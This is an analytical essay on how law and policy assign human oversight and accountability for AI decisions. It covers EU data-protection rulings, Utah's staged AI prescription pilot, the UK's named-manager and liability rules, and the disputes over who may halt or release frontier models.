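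Article 14 of the AI Act requires that a person be able to intervene, whereas Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so its application depends on whether a person really took part. Under guidelines that Europe's data protection authorities revised in 2018, a bank cannot avoid Article 22 by paying a clerk to click "confirm". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data.

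The person who signs off on a decision may work for a different company from the one whose machine produced the score. The EU's Court of Justice ruled on such a case in December 2023, involving SCHUFA, Germany's main credit-scoring agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA supplied it with a score. She asked SCHUFA what data it held and how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA explained its method in general terms but kept the weighting of the factors secret, and argued that the lender had made the decision.

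The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a consumer loan in almost every case. SCHUFA's interpretation would also have left a gap in the law, because it could have withheld its reasoning on the ground that it did not make the decision, and the lender could not have explained a score it did not understand.

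The Court therefore located the decision at the point where the outcome was settled, even if someone signed off on it later. The model's score is probably the decision if our bank's officers reverse one refusal in 200, but probably not if they read the files and reverse one in five. The Court set no figure, and a low reversal rate is ambiguous because the officers may be passive or the model may be good. Checking how long officers spend on a file, and whether they see anything besides the score, would help to distinguish these explanations.

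A later judgment in February 2025 made the right more useful. An Austrian woman had been refused a mobile phone contract costing ten euros a month after an automated credit check. The Court held that someone in her position can demand an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles the company actually applied to their data, and that a complex formula is not enough.

### Singapore, South Korea and the United States

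Other governments also match oversight to risk, but they judge risk by different criteria. Under Singapore's 2026 framework for AI agents, it depends on the individual action. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, lists areas of use, much as the EU does. In the United States, the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued memo M-25-21 in April 2025 to govern how federal agencies use AI. Under the memo, risk depends on how much weight a system's output has in a decision.

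| | Decisions covered | What the human must be able to do | Who answers | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore: agentic AI framework | Actions by AI agents, especially high-stakes or irreversible ones | Approve significant steps beforehand, interrupt the agent and audit its work | The organisation that deploys the agent | No, though general law still applies |
| South Korea: AI Basic Act | "High-impact" AI in listed areas, such as health care, energy, hiring and loan screening | Manage and supervise the system; the act itself gives little detail | Companies that develop AI or offer products and services that use it | Yes, but a fine for poor oversight follows only if a company ignores a government order |
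| United States: OMB memo M-25-21 | Federal uses in which AI output is a principal basis for a decision with a significant effect on rights or safety | Oversee and intervene, with a fail-safe where practicable; hear appeals where appropriate | The federal agency that uses the system | Yes, on federal agencies only; an agency's chief AI officer can waive requirements in writing |

Whether a government bases oversight on uses or on individual actions affects which risks it covers. Suppose an agent in our bank's purchasing department pays suppliers. Neither the EU's list nor South Korea's includes this use, so neither law would require human oversight of it as high-risk or high-impact. Singapore's framework would have a person approve the payment because it is hard to reverse. But a model that ranks job applicants takes no action that would trigger an approval, so lists of uses handle it better.

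Like the SCHUFA judgment, the American test depends on how heavily a decision relies on the machine. Under the memo, a use can be high-impact even if a person oversees the decision, so an agency cannot leave the category just by adding a reviewer. The waiver is a larger gap, because the chief AI officer who grants it works for the agency that wants to use the system. The officer may waive a requirement after finding in writing that it would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations.

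*An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S et al., 2026) warns against treating legal force as a measure of quality, because voluntary guidance can explain a practice in more detail than a binding law but carry no penalty. Singapore's guidance and South Korea's act differ in this way. A Singaporean engineer who wants to know when an agent should pause for approval will find an answer in the guidance, but can ignore it. A South Korean company must supervise its high-impact AI, but the act explains little about what supervision involves. The South Korean government has also said that it will not impose fines for at least the first year.

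### Utah's acne prescriptions

These rules sort AI systems before anyone knows how well they will perform in ordinary use. The US state of Utah has tried loosening oversight as results come in. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reported that in October 2026 the state let an AI system from Nolla Health, a start-up, issue initial prescriptions for acne under three stages of physician oversight. Patients fill in a questionnaire and scan their faces with a phone. The system may choose only from preapproved topical treatments, and it does not treat children or severe acne (ASCO AI in Oncology, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, 2026).

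For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before the patient receives it. According to Lund (2026), in *Utah medical company announces ‘AI-powered prescriptions’*, the company describes a stricter process in which two physicians independently review each prescription. In either version, the AI only proposes prescriptions, and the physicians in the loop have final authority over each one.

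For roughly the next 500 patients, the system issues prescriptions itself and a physician reviews every case afterwards. The physician can still stop a treatment but no longer decides whether it starts. ASCO AI in Oncology reports daily reviews, while the company promises them at least weekly. On a weekly schedule, a patient might use the wrong cream for six days before a doctor looks at the case. For acne this is probably tolerable, since the patient can stop using the cream. If the system prescribed a single powerful injection, a review six days later would come too late for the doctor to stop the treatment.

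After that, a physician checks only a sample. ASCO AI in Oncology describes weekly reviews of a sample, while the company's post describes monthly reviews of 10 percent of prescriptions, plus every case involving a side effect or referred to a clinician by the system. For most patients, the AI now makes the final decision, and no doctor sees the prescription unless something goes wrong or the patient asks.

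A sample of this kind protects patients as a group much better than it protects any one of them. If the reviewer checks a random tenth of prescriptions, a single wrong one has a 90 percent chance of being missed. But if the same fault affects 20 patients, the chance that the sample includes at least one of them is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 percent. With 44 patients it is 99 percent. The physician now inspects the system instead of giving a second opinion on each patient, and can find a repeated fault but will miss most isolated ones.

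As doctors give up control over the system's decisions, state officials gain a say in how it is used. They take no part in individual prescriptions, but the company needs the state's written approval to move from one stage to the next. The company must also show 95 percent agreement with physicians and no serious adverse events, and the first two stages must last at least four and eight weeks. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the office cannot grant such a pilot alone and has to work with the agency that regulates the profession.

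The 95 percent agreement on which those officials decide means that physicians may have disagreed with the AI about five of the first hundred patients. In the first stage, physicians can correct those five prescriptions. At the same rate in the last stage, five in every hundred patients would receive a prescription that a physician would not have chosen, though many of these may be reasonable alternatives. The bar is also no higher than the agreement rate the company says the AI had reached before the pilot, which ASCO AI in Oncology reports as more than 96 percent.

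Officials can easily read too much into an absence of serious harm. If nothing goes badly wrong in 100 patients, the true rate of serious harm could still be as high as 3 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. After 500 patients without an incident, that upper limit falls to about 0.6 percent, which would be fairly reassuring for a skin cream but alarming for a heart drug.

Officials also depend on the company for much of what they know. The AI office's director told KSL that the company sends the state monthly reports on how many patients it has served and what outcomes it has observed (*Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*). Side effects that a physician misses or a patient never mentions do not appear in those reports.

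Responsibility changes much less than authority from stage to stage. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), Nolla's contract with the state, makes the company "fully responsible" for monitoring and operating the service at every stage. Nolla may not use its terms of service to disclaim liability for physical, medical or legal harm that the AI's output causes. This places liability with the company that designed the system and profits from it, and avoids making doctors answer for prescriptions they never saw. The contract preserves the right of injured patients and the state to seek a remedy, except for the state's professional licensing division, which would ordinarily act against someone who prescribes badly.

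Utah's own agencies also disagree about who should judge such systems. In an earlier pilot, which began in January 2026, the state let an AI from the company Doctronic renew existing prescriptions. According to the law firm Hooper Lundy, the state's medical licensing board argued that it was best placed to judge whether a renewal met the standard of care, but the AI office declined to suspend the pilot and found that the platform was operating safely. Sara Gerke, a law professor, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive its own rules but not federal ones, and asked whether Nolla's system is a medical device that needs federal approval.

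### Drawing the classes before the risks are known

A critic can accept that attention is scarce and still reject risk classes, because someone has to define them in advance, which involves some guessing when the technology is new. The European Commission's April 2021 draft of the AI Act had no rules specifically for general-purpose models. ChatGPT appeared 19 months later, and legislators had to add a chapter on such models before passing the law. Agents now raise the same difficulty. Prabhakar and colleagues note that an agent can change an outside system before anyone reviews the result, and that existing policies often don't directly address who has authority to intervene.

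Underestimated risks are also harder to notice than overestimated ones. Regulators and companies watch the systems they have classed as dangerous, so they are likely to discover if one is safer than they thought. Fewer people watch the systems classed as harmless. A ride-hailing company might reasonably treat each trip as trivial and never notice that its model has started to keep drivers away from a poor neighbourhood, because no single trip would look wrong.

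Even a correct risk classification can go out of date, because an AI system can change after approval. In a commentary on the Doctronic pilot, reported by TechTarget, the health-law scholar Michelle Mello warned of this "scope creep": once a health system has accepted an AI tool, the vendor may be able to change it significantly with less scrutiny than at the start. Nolla's contract limits this danger because the company may offer only the services in its proposal, and all parties must agree to any amendment in writing. But Nolla's medical adviser already hopes to treat patients from the age of 13 and sees promise in testing for urinary infections and influenza. Each of these changes would need a new judgement about risk, and the state could learn little about them from several hundred adults with acne.

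Defenders of proportionate oversight reply that lawmakers can revise the risk classes. The Commission must review the EU's high-risk list every year and can add uses to it without a new law, though only within the eight existing areas. Regulators can also act against a high-risk system that complies with every rule but is still dangerous. Utah's method goes further, because the state lightens oversight only after a system has shown good results, and it can refuse to move the system to the next stage.

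This is a good answer for harms that are frequent and visible, which a few hundred cases will reveal. It is much weaker for harms that are rare or slow, and weakest for irreversible ones, because the evidence arrives after the damage is done. Reserving some attention for decisions that everyone believes are safe would address this better than requiring human approval of every decision, which would return our loan officers to one minute per file. If the bank's officers spent one of their seventy hours each day on files chosen at random from those they would otherwise never see, each remaining high-risk refusal would still get more than 20 minutes.

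## Holding people answerable without approving every decision

Our bank's model will decide most applications without anyone reading them, however the bank divides its officers' time. Supporters of the third position accept this, but they want a particular person or company to be accountable for everything the model does, including refusals no employee saw. They expect this to protect applicants better than having someone sign each file.

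A restaurant owner does not taste every dish but is still answerable if forty customers fall ill. Owners know this, so they buy decent fridges and check where the meat comes from, which prevents far more illness than tasting every dish would. A bank manager who will have to explain a thousand wrongful refusals has a similar reason to test the AI model before launch and to find out quickly when it goes wrong.

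Approving every decision looks weak by comparison. Suppose an AI agent proposes 3,000 payments a day and one employee confirms them all in a seven-hour shift, with just over eight seconds for each. If a payment is fraudulent, the bank can prove that a person approved it, but an investigator would learn almost nothing from that approval about why the agent proposed the payment.

Supporters of this approach ask for more than a declaration that humans are ultimately responsible, which China's 2021 norms already contain. A court cannot fine humans in general, so someone has to decide in advance who will answer for what, and what that person must do to avoid blame.

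### Named managers in British finance

Financial regulators have been moving towards this view. In May 2026, *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reported that officials from the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulation internationally, thought retaining overall accountability was more important than keeping a human in the loop. They warned that checking individual outputs was inadequate for managing the risks of generative AI. They wanted firms to make someone responsible for the integrity of the whole process, as firms would have done before using AI in it.

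The difference matters when an error happens early in a process. Suppose our bank uses AI to answer complaints, and the system looks up the wrong customer's account before drafting a reply. An employee who reads only the draft sees a polite, plausible letter. Whoever is responsible for the whole process also has a reason to check the look-up.

In June the Bank's deputy governor, Sarah Breeden, said that relying on a human in the loop for every action an agent takes was "unlikely to be realistic", according to Reuters (Seers, 2026). She added that more sophisticated governance and accountability frameworks might be needed, in a passage that the law firm Burges Salmon quotes. So the Bank doubted that its accountability rules were enough for agents, after years of saying that existing frameworks could contain the risks of AI.

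Banks and insurers had told the Bank of England much the same at three meetings in late 2025. According to the Bank's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026), participants said that agents challenged the idea of a human in the loop, and several wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and limits on what a system can do. Firms have an interest in this, since human reviewers cost money. But they also admitted that their usual way of validating a model, understanding how its inputs lead to its outputs, was not tenable for increasingly complex AI. A manager may therefore have to answer for a system that nobody at the firm can fully explain.

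Britain already makes senior bank managers personally answerable through the Senior Managers Regime, which grew out of the financial crisis. In 2013 a parliamentary commission found that top bankers had escaped blame by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. Since 2016 senior managers at banks have needed a regulator's approval to take up their posts, and each has a written statement of their responsibilities. The bank must also keep a map of these responsibilities, so that every important activity has a manager who answers for it.

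If the bank breaks a rule, the regulator can penalise a manager who was responsible for the activity and did not take reasonable steps to prevent the breach. The manager need not have known about any individual decision. Parliament originally wanted managers to prove they had acted reasonably, but in 2016 it put the burden of proof on the regulator.

In 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer platform, and many of them could not get into their accounts. The chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, had relied on the supplier's assurances that the platform was ready. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, fined him £81,620 for failing to take reasonable steps to ensure that TSB managed the supplier properly. The regulator did not have to show that he had written bad code or approved a faulty transaction. By the same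 reasoning, a manager who buys a loan model should not simply take the developer's word that it works.

The regulators have applied the regime to AI, although it was not designed for that purpose. The Bank of England's *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* states that the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) explained in 2022 how their rules applied to AI, and that in 2023 the Bank issued principles for managing model risk. Under those principles, a bank should give a senior manager overall responsibility for model risk.

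What counts as a reasonable step is less clear. According to Slaughter and May's *New winds blowing*, Breeden reported in a 2024 speech that only a third of surveyed firms said they completely understood the AI they used, and hinted at guidance on what regulators might expect of managers. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee asked the FCA to publish guidance on this by the end of the year. Without it, a manager might argue that it was reasonable to understand AI no better than managers at other firms did. If regulators accepted that argument, managers could again use ignorance as an excuse, which the regime was meant to prevent.

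The FSB has proposed 12 sound practices for financial institutions that adopt AI. The first four concern governance across the organisation, including the "pivotal role" of the board and senior management, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *FSB consults on sound practices for responsible adoption of AI* (2026). These practices start with a decision about the AI system itself, namely whether and how the firm should adopt it.

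### Meaningful human involvement

A fine on a manager does not tell customers why the bank refused their loan, so they have to rely on other rules. In the UK, their rights depend partly on whether a person took a real part in the decision.

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 treats a decision as solely automated if there was no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it. It also loosened the UK's version of Article 22 of the GDPR, so organisations may now automate most significant decisions without relying on a contract, legal authority or explicit consent, though stricter limits on sensitive data remain. In exchange, since 5 February 2026 an organisation that automates such a decision has had to tell the person affected about it, hear their side, let them challenge the outcome and bring in a human if they ask (Huq, 2026, *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*).

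These safeguards do not apply where human involvement was meaningful, even if the AI strongly influenced the outcome. Suppose two banks refuse the same applicant based on the same score. The first refuses automatically, so the applicant can demand that a person review the case. At the second, an officer has already reviewed it, so the applicant has no such right. This is reasonable if the officer considered the application properly, but if the officer spent eight seconds on it and the bank calls that meaningful, the applicant is worse off than with the automatic refusal. The applicant would have to challenge the bank's description without knowing what the officer did.

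Much therefore depends on the word "meaningful", which Parliament did not define. Anyone judging a case must consider how far the decision relied on profiling, the use of personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person. Ministers can also make regulations about which kinds of involvement count. The most useful reading is probably that the reviewer must have the information, competence, time and power to reach a different result.

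Huq argues that older law can fill part of the gap when the decision-maker is a public authority. In the *Tameside* case, which the House of Lords decided in 1976, a minister had ordered a council to go ahead with a plan to replace its grammar schools. He thought the council could not select pupils in time because teachers had threatened not to cooperate, but he had not found out whether it could do so without the teachers. Lord Diplock concluded that the minister had not taken reasonable steps to get the information he needed.

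Huq would extend this duty to the AI system itself. If a council officer stops somebody's housing benefit because of a fraud score, the council should have checked both the facts of that case and whether the system is suitable and reliable, and it should inquire further the more it relies on the score. This puts the duty on the council, which chose the system and can test it, rather than on the officer, who usually can't. But courts step in only if no reasonable authority would have been satisfied with the council's inquiries, so a council could do a rather poor job and still win. The duty also does not bind our bank, which is a private company.

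### The Joint Committee's report

The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights examined these gaps in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (September 2026), after holding ten hearings and taking more than 70 pieces of written evidence. It concluded that having a human in the loop is not enough in itself to make human involvement meaningful. Crick, a chief scientific adviser in the UK government writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Human rights in the loop* (2026) that a reviewer should be informed and independent enough to form an objective view that is not simply shaped by the system's output. Crick adds that the reviewer also needs permission and practical power to act on that view in the time available.

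A loan officer who sees "high risk" at the top of the screen cannot easily judge the application independently. The bank could hide the score until the officer had recorded a provisional decision, but then the officer would have to read the whole file, and the model would save much less time. Our bank could do this for a sample of applications, but not for 4,000 a day.

The committee was at least as concerned with who bears the consequences. It found that AI developers have far too much freedom to pass liability on to deployers, who often have fewer resources and are less able to identify the risks. In its summary, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), it pointed out that UK laws apply mainly when someone deploys a system. Regulators cannot test a system before its release or stop a release they think poses an unacceptable risk.

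Rijo (2026) reports in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* that the committee believes responsibility should rest with whoever is best able to prevent the harm. It recommended a new AI Bill that would require all developers and deployers to carry out due diligence checks, graded by their role and the seriousness of the risk. High-risk systems would need prior approval, and a single independent regulator could impose sanctions. People would have to be told when AI is used in decisions that significantly affect them. The committee also wanted to ban some kinds of AI outright, including software that infers people's emotions and very powerful systems that could evade human control.

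Grading duties by role also avoids placing too much responsibility on developers. If a hospital used a general chatbot to calculate drug doses against the developer's clear instructions, it would be odd to hold the developer mainly responsible. But a developer that sells a dosing system knows how hospitals will use it and can test it on far more cases than any one hospital can.

None of this is law. In July 2024 the government promised legislation on the most powerful models, but no bill had appeared by October 2026. Its reply to the committee was due on 14 November and had not arrived by 1 December, when campaigners complained in the Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026). The AI minister, Narayan (2026), had written in September that the government was considering the full range of possible interventions. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), from a second parliamentary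 committee, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, then listed liability and redress among the gaps in UK regulation.

### Justifying the algorithm first

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), Ben Green thinks that governments are wrong to start with human oversight. His criticism draws on a review of 41 policies that prescribe it, as Crick recounts. Some restrict fully automated decisions, some stress that officials may depart from the algorithm's output, and some require officials' input to be "meaningful". In each case, an agency can adopt a doubtful algorithm and reassure the public that a person will catch its mistakes.

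Green would require the agency to show, before it adopts the algorithm, that an algorithm is appropriate for the decision, and to produce evidence that its proposed human oversight works. The public could then review this justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval.

Suppose a benefits agency wants to use an algorithm to flag fraud and says that caseworkers will correct its errors. The agency could test this on 500 old cases whose true outcomes it knows, 50 of which the algorithm got wrong. If the caseworkers correct 10 of those 50 but also overturn 15 of the 450 correct results, the final decisions contain 55 errors, five more than the algorithm made alone. These numbers are invented, but without such a test the agency cannot know whether its caseworkers reduce errors or add to them.

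Green's test doesn't have to require that an algorithm be nearly perfect. The agency could justify adopting one by showing that it makes fewer errors than its present caseworkers. A critic could fairly object that requiring near perfection would set a higher standard for algorithms than for people, since caseworkers without an algorithm also make mistakes and nobody asked them for a study before letting them decide. If approval takes two years, claimants may also spend those years with a worse system. A more serious limit is that Green wrote about governments. No public vote decides which model our bank may buy, and the closest equivalent would be the prior approval that the Joint Committee wants for high-risk systems.

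Green's proposal also strengthens the case for named managers. A manager who had to sign the justification could not later blame the reviewers for missing errors, because the manager had told everyone that the reviewers would catch them. If a bank names a manager only after the system is running, the manager may inherit a bad system and have little choice but to defend it.

### The moral crumple zone

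The main objection to relying on accountability is that it may fall on the wrong person. Madeleine Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that in a highly automated system, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, even with little control over the technology, and so protects the technology's reputation. Her examples include the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, in which the autopilot disconnected and left the pilots to make sense of conflicting readings.

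A fatal accident in Arizona in March 2018 fits the description fairly well. A test car driven by Uber's self-driving system hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking her bicycle across a road. The system had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never correctly predicted her path. Uber kept the car's built-in emergency braking off whenever its own system was driving, and relied on the operator behind the wheel, Rafaela Vasquez, to step in. Investigators found that Vasquez had been looking at her phone.

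Uber settled with Herzberg's family within two weeks of the crash, and prosecutors later found no basis for charging the company with a crime. They did charge Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of probation. Watching the road was her job, but federal investigators also criticised Uber for doing too little about people's tendency to stop paying attention when they supervise automation. Uber could have kept a second person in the car, as it had until a few months earlier.

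Naming a senior manager helps avoid this, because a senior manager can refuse to buy a system, hire more reviewers or shut the system down. The danger returns if a company gives the title to someone junior. Our bank might make a junior analyst the "owner" of its loan model without giving that analyst the power to withdraw it. One test is whether the person could have said no. If the analyst asked for a delay and the directors launched the model anyway, the directors should answer for it.

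The opposite failure is that nobody is held responsible. If the developer took reasonable care in testing its model, the bank in buying it and the officer in reviewing it, the regulator has no one to penalise, even though a family has lost its house. The family's compensation then depends on whether the law requires somebody to be at fault.

### Who pays for one overdose

Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to recommend doses of a blood thinner. The system misreads one patient's kidney test results, which are reported in an unusual unit, and recommends five times the right dose. A nurse who has to confirm 300 recommendations in a shift confirms it. The patient has a brain bleed, and the care and lost earnings come to $300,000.

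In California, neither the hospital nor the developer can defend itself by arguing that the AI acted on its own. Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026, removes this defence for anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm. But it creates no new duty to pay, so the patient must still prove a claim under ordinary law, for instance that the hospital was negligent in giving a nurse 300 doses to confirm. California courts have also not settled whether software counts as a product whose maker can be liable without negligence.

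The defendants can still argue about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. If the developer can't blame the machine, it has more reason to blame the nurse, so the law could make the nurse more of a crumple zone. Suppose a jury finds the hospital, including its nurse, 60 percent at fault and the developer 40 percent. The patient can generally collect the whole 300,000 dollars from either. For pain and suffering, each owes only its own share, so if the developer is bankrupt, the patient loses 40 percent of that award.

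The European Union's new Product Liability Directive gives this patient a better claim. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. The patient must prove that the system was defective and caused the injury, but not that the developer was careless. A court can order the developer to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if the developer refuses. Misreading a common kidney test would probably count as a defect.

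The developer must then pay the patient in full, despite the nurse's mistake, though it may try to recover part of the money from the hospital under national law. The developer cannot use a contract to limit its liability to the patient, even one that makes the hospital responsible for every error. This approach comes closest to what the Joint Committee asked for. If the same fault would injure one patient in each of 40 hospitals, the total harm is 12 million dollars, and the developer might have found the fault with a single test costing 50,000 dollars. Making the developer pay gives it a strong reason to run the test.

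In the UK, the hospital would most likely pay if the patient could prove that it or its staff were negligent. It is unclear whether the UK's product liability law, which dates from 1987, covers software that is not part of a physical object. The hospital's contract might also prevent it from recovering anything from the developer.

In all three places the nurse is unlikely to pay personally, since employers usually answer for their employees' mistakes. Liability law therefore partly answers Elish's objection, but it does not stop the hospital from dismissing the nurse or a licensing board from taking away the nurse's licence. Those decisions depend on how the hospital and the board judge the nurse's part in the error, and a record showing that the nurse clicked "confirm" makes it easy to judge the nurse harshly.

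Liability under the European directive also depends on the kind of harm. The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of personal data files, but not purely financial loss or discrimination. If our bank's model wrongly refuses a mortgage and the family loses 10,000 euros, they cannot claim compensation under the directive. They would have to rely on data protection law, discrimination law or national rules on fault, and might struggle to prove what went wrong inside the model.

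In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, partly for cases like this. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems, and in some cases would have presumed that a company's fault had caused the system's output unless the company proved otherwise. The family would still have had to show fault, but with much better access to the evidence. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and formally withdrew it later that year.

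Even the strictest liability works only up to what a company can pay. A developer worth 50 million dollars loses at most 50 million, whether its system causes 50 million dollars of harm or 5 billion. Compulsory insurance would raise that limit, and insurers might demand better testing before offering cover. But no insurer could compensate the victims of a catastrophe on the scale that TC260 fears, and there might be nobody left who is able to sue. For harms of that size, someone must have the power to stop the system beforehand.

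## Who decides whether a frontier model is trained, released or stopped

Our bank can withdraw its loan model, but it has no say in whether a developer trains or sells a frontier model. Until 2026, American developers made those decisions largely by themselves. In June, the US government forced one of them to take two new models off the market within hours. Developers, the White House and Congress have since argued over who should make the final decision.

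A model can do damage before release if thieves steal it or the developer uses it to build its successor. Preventing that requires the power to halt training or limit how the developer uses the model internally, so control over release alone is not enough. After release, a model is easy to stop while it runs only on the developer's computers. But if the developer publishes the model's weights, the billions of numbers that let anyone with enough computing power run a copy, nobody can recall the copies, so the decision to publish the weights is the last chance to stop the model.

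### The developer sees the danger first

In April 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, warned officials in Washington that its new model Mythos was good at finding software flaws that hackers could exploit, according to O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*. No law required the company to hold Mythos back, but it offered the model to only a handful of partners, according to CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). A regulator would have had to learn that the model existed, obtain it and test it before reaching the same decision.

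The large developers have policies for such cases. Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, as Wang summarises it, the company sets capability thresholds, writes risk reports, requires executives to approve decisions and sometimes asks for an external review. A model that passes a capability threshold, for example by being able to give real help to someone making a biological weapon, needs stronger safeguards. Under OpenAI's similar *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a group of safety staff reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership decides. Both policies have particular people sign the decision before the model is released, which meets a demand from the previous section.

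Those people also work for the company that profits from the release. Suppose a new model would earn its developer 10 million dollars a day, and another month of testing would cut the chance of a 50-billion-dollar disaster by one percentage point. The month costs the company 300 million dollars and saves the public 500 million on average. But if the company would pay only a tenth of the damage, the month saves it just 50 million, so it releases the model. These figures are invented, but companies do face this kind of pressure. O'Brien reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic were exploring a stock-market listing in June 2026, when a delayed release could lower the share price.

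A company can also rewrite its own policy. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise not to train a more capable model unless it already had adequate safeguards, Time magazine reported. OpenAI's framework lets the company relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. This makes some sense, because a developer that waits alone loses customers and protects the public only until the rival's model arrives. The same reasoning supports a rule that binds every developer, which no single developer can make.

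### The deployer bears the consequences

Wang argues that once a company deploys a model, the organisation that authorises an action and answers for the result should have the final say on whether it goes ahead, not the developer. Suppose a bank's AI agent wants to send a customer's file to an outside law firm. The developer can train the model to be careful with personal data, but the bank, unlike the developer, can know whether it has approved this firm and whether the address belongs to the firm or to one of its employees.

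Wang compares the two arrangements on six criteria:

| Criterion | What it asks | Developer decides | Deployer decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consequence alignment | Does whoever decides also bear the consequences? | Weak to moderate | Strong |
| Context sensitivity | Can they distinguish actions that look alike but differ in their setting? | Moderate | Strong |
| Runtime portability | Do the controls still work across software from several suppliers? | Weak | Strong |
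| Evidentiary closure | Does a record remain of what happened and who reviewed it? | Moderate | Strong |
| Frontier-risk visibility | Can they see a model's new dangers early? | Strong | Moderate |
| Anti-concentration | Does the arrangement keep power from collecting in a few firms? | Weak | Strong |

The deployer scores better on five of the six criteria, but that result depends largely on which criteria were chosen. Wang, of Ond Holdings Inc. in Toronto, recommends a scheme from an earlier paper on "Proof-Carrying Agent Actions", which attaches a portable record of approval and outcome to each action. That scheme is designed to provide portability and record-keeping. The table also doesn't weight the criteria, although for a model that might help somebody start a pandemic, seeing the danger early matters far more than whether the controls work with another supplier's software. Even the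 deployer's "moderate" rating for seeing danger early seems generous, since Wang concedes that no downstream company may be able to observe a jump in dangerous capabilities in time.

Wang also finds that public frameworks mostly lean towards deployers. NIST's risk framework and Singapore's guidance on agents do so strongly, and Japan's guidelines for business also lean that way. Canada is in the middle because its voluntary code gives complementary roles to developers and managers of AI systems. Only the EU leans towards developers.

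This evidence is weaker than it looks, because guidance addressed to companies that use AI will naturally cover what those companies should do. A government that omits from it who may release a model has not left that choice to the companies. For the United States, Wang relies on a voluntary framework, but in the month the paper appeared, the US Commerce Department took two models away from every deployer at once.

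Wang largely gives up the case for deployer authority over frontier models themselves. Wang accepts that a developer may deserve an emergency veto over a catastrophic release, and that strong upstream authority is "often necessary" in deciding whether to release or scale a model at all. The deployer's claim is therefore to the final say over how a model is used. That claim is good for the bank and the law firm, because the bank will lose the customer, and perhaps pay a fine, if the file goes astray. It is much weaker when the harm falls on outsiders.

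### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The US military and Anthropic have fought over who makes these decisions. Anthropic wanted assurances that nobody would use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused any restrictions, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026). The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude.

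A company that makes artillery shells does not choose the army's targets. Generals answer to an elected president, and they cannot plan an operation around software if its supplier might object halfway through. But Anthropic knows better than the Pentagon how often its model makes mistakes, and sellers can normally refuse to supply a product for a purpose they consider dangerous or wrong.

In August a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, reports that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. In October Anthropic asked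 the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

Neither ruling forces Anthropic to sell Claude without limits or forces the Pentagon to accept limits. But the surviving designation makes it expensive for a developer to insist on them, and other developers will have noticed. Developers are useful in an emergency because they can update or withdraw their models, but the appeals court's reasoning could also apply to any developer that keeps that power.

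On Wang's principle, the Pentagon should have the final say because it deploys the AI. Yet if it wrongly spies on a million Americans, those Americans bear most of the consequences. Taken literally, the principle would give them the final say, so in practice Congress should decide by law what the military may do with AI. A law would settle the matter better than a contract, which binds only one supplier and which either side can walk away from.

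### The state stops two models

A state can consider harm to people who are neither customers nor shareholders. It can bind every developer within its borders, so that careful companies do not lose out to careless ones, and it may have secret intelligence about who is trying to misuse a model. Voters can remove officials who make bad decisions. These are strong reasons in theory for letting the state decide, and the United States tried it in 2026.

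In early June Trump signed an executive order allowing the government to vet the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release, if developers agreed. In a letter Anthropic received on 12 June, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals, including the company's own employees, from using Mythos 5 or Fable 5 without a licence. Fable 5 was a version of Mythos with stronger safeguards that Anthropic had released to the public days earlier. Gizmodo reported that the company had less than ninety minutes to comply. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

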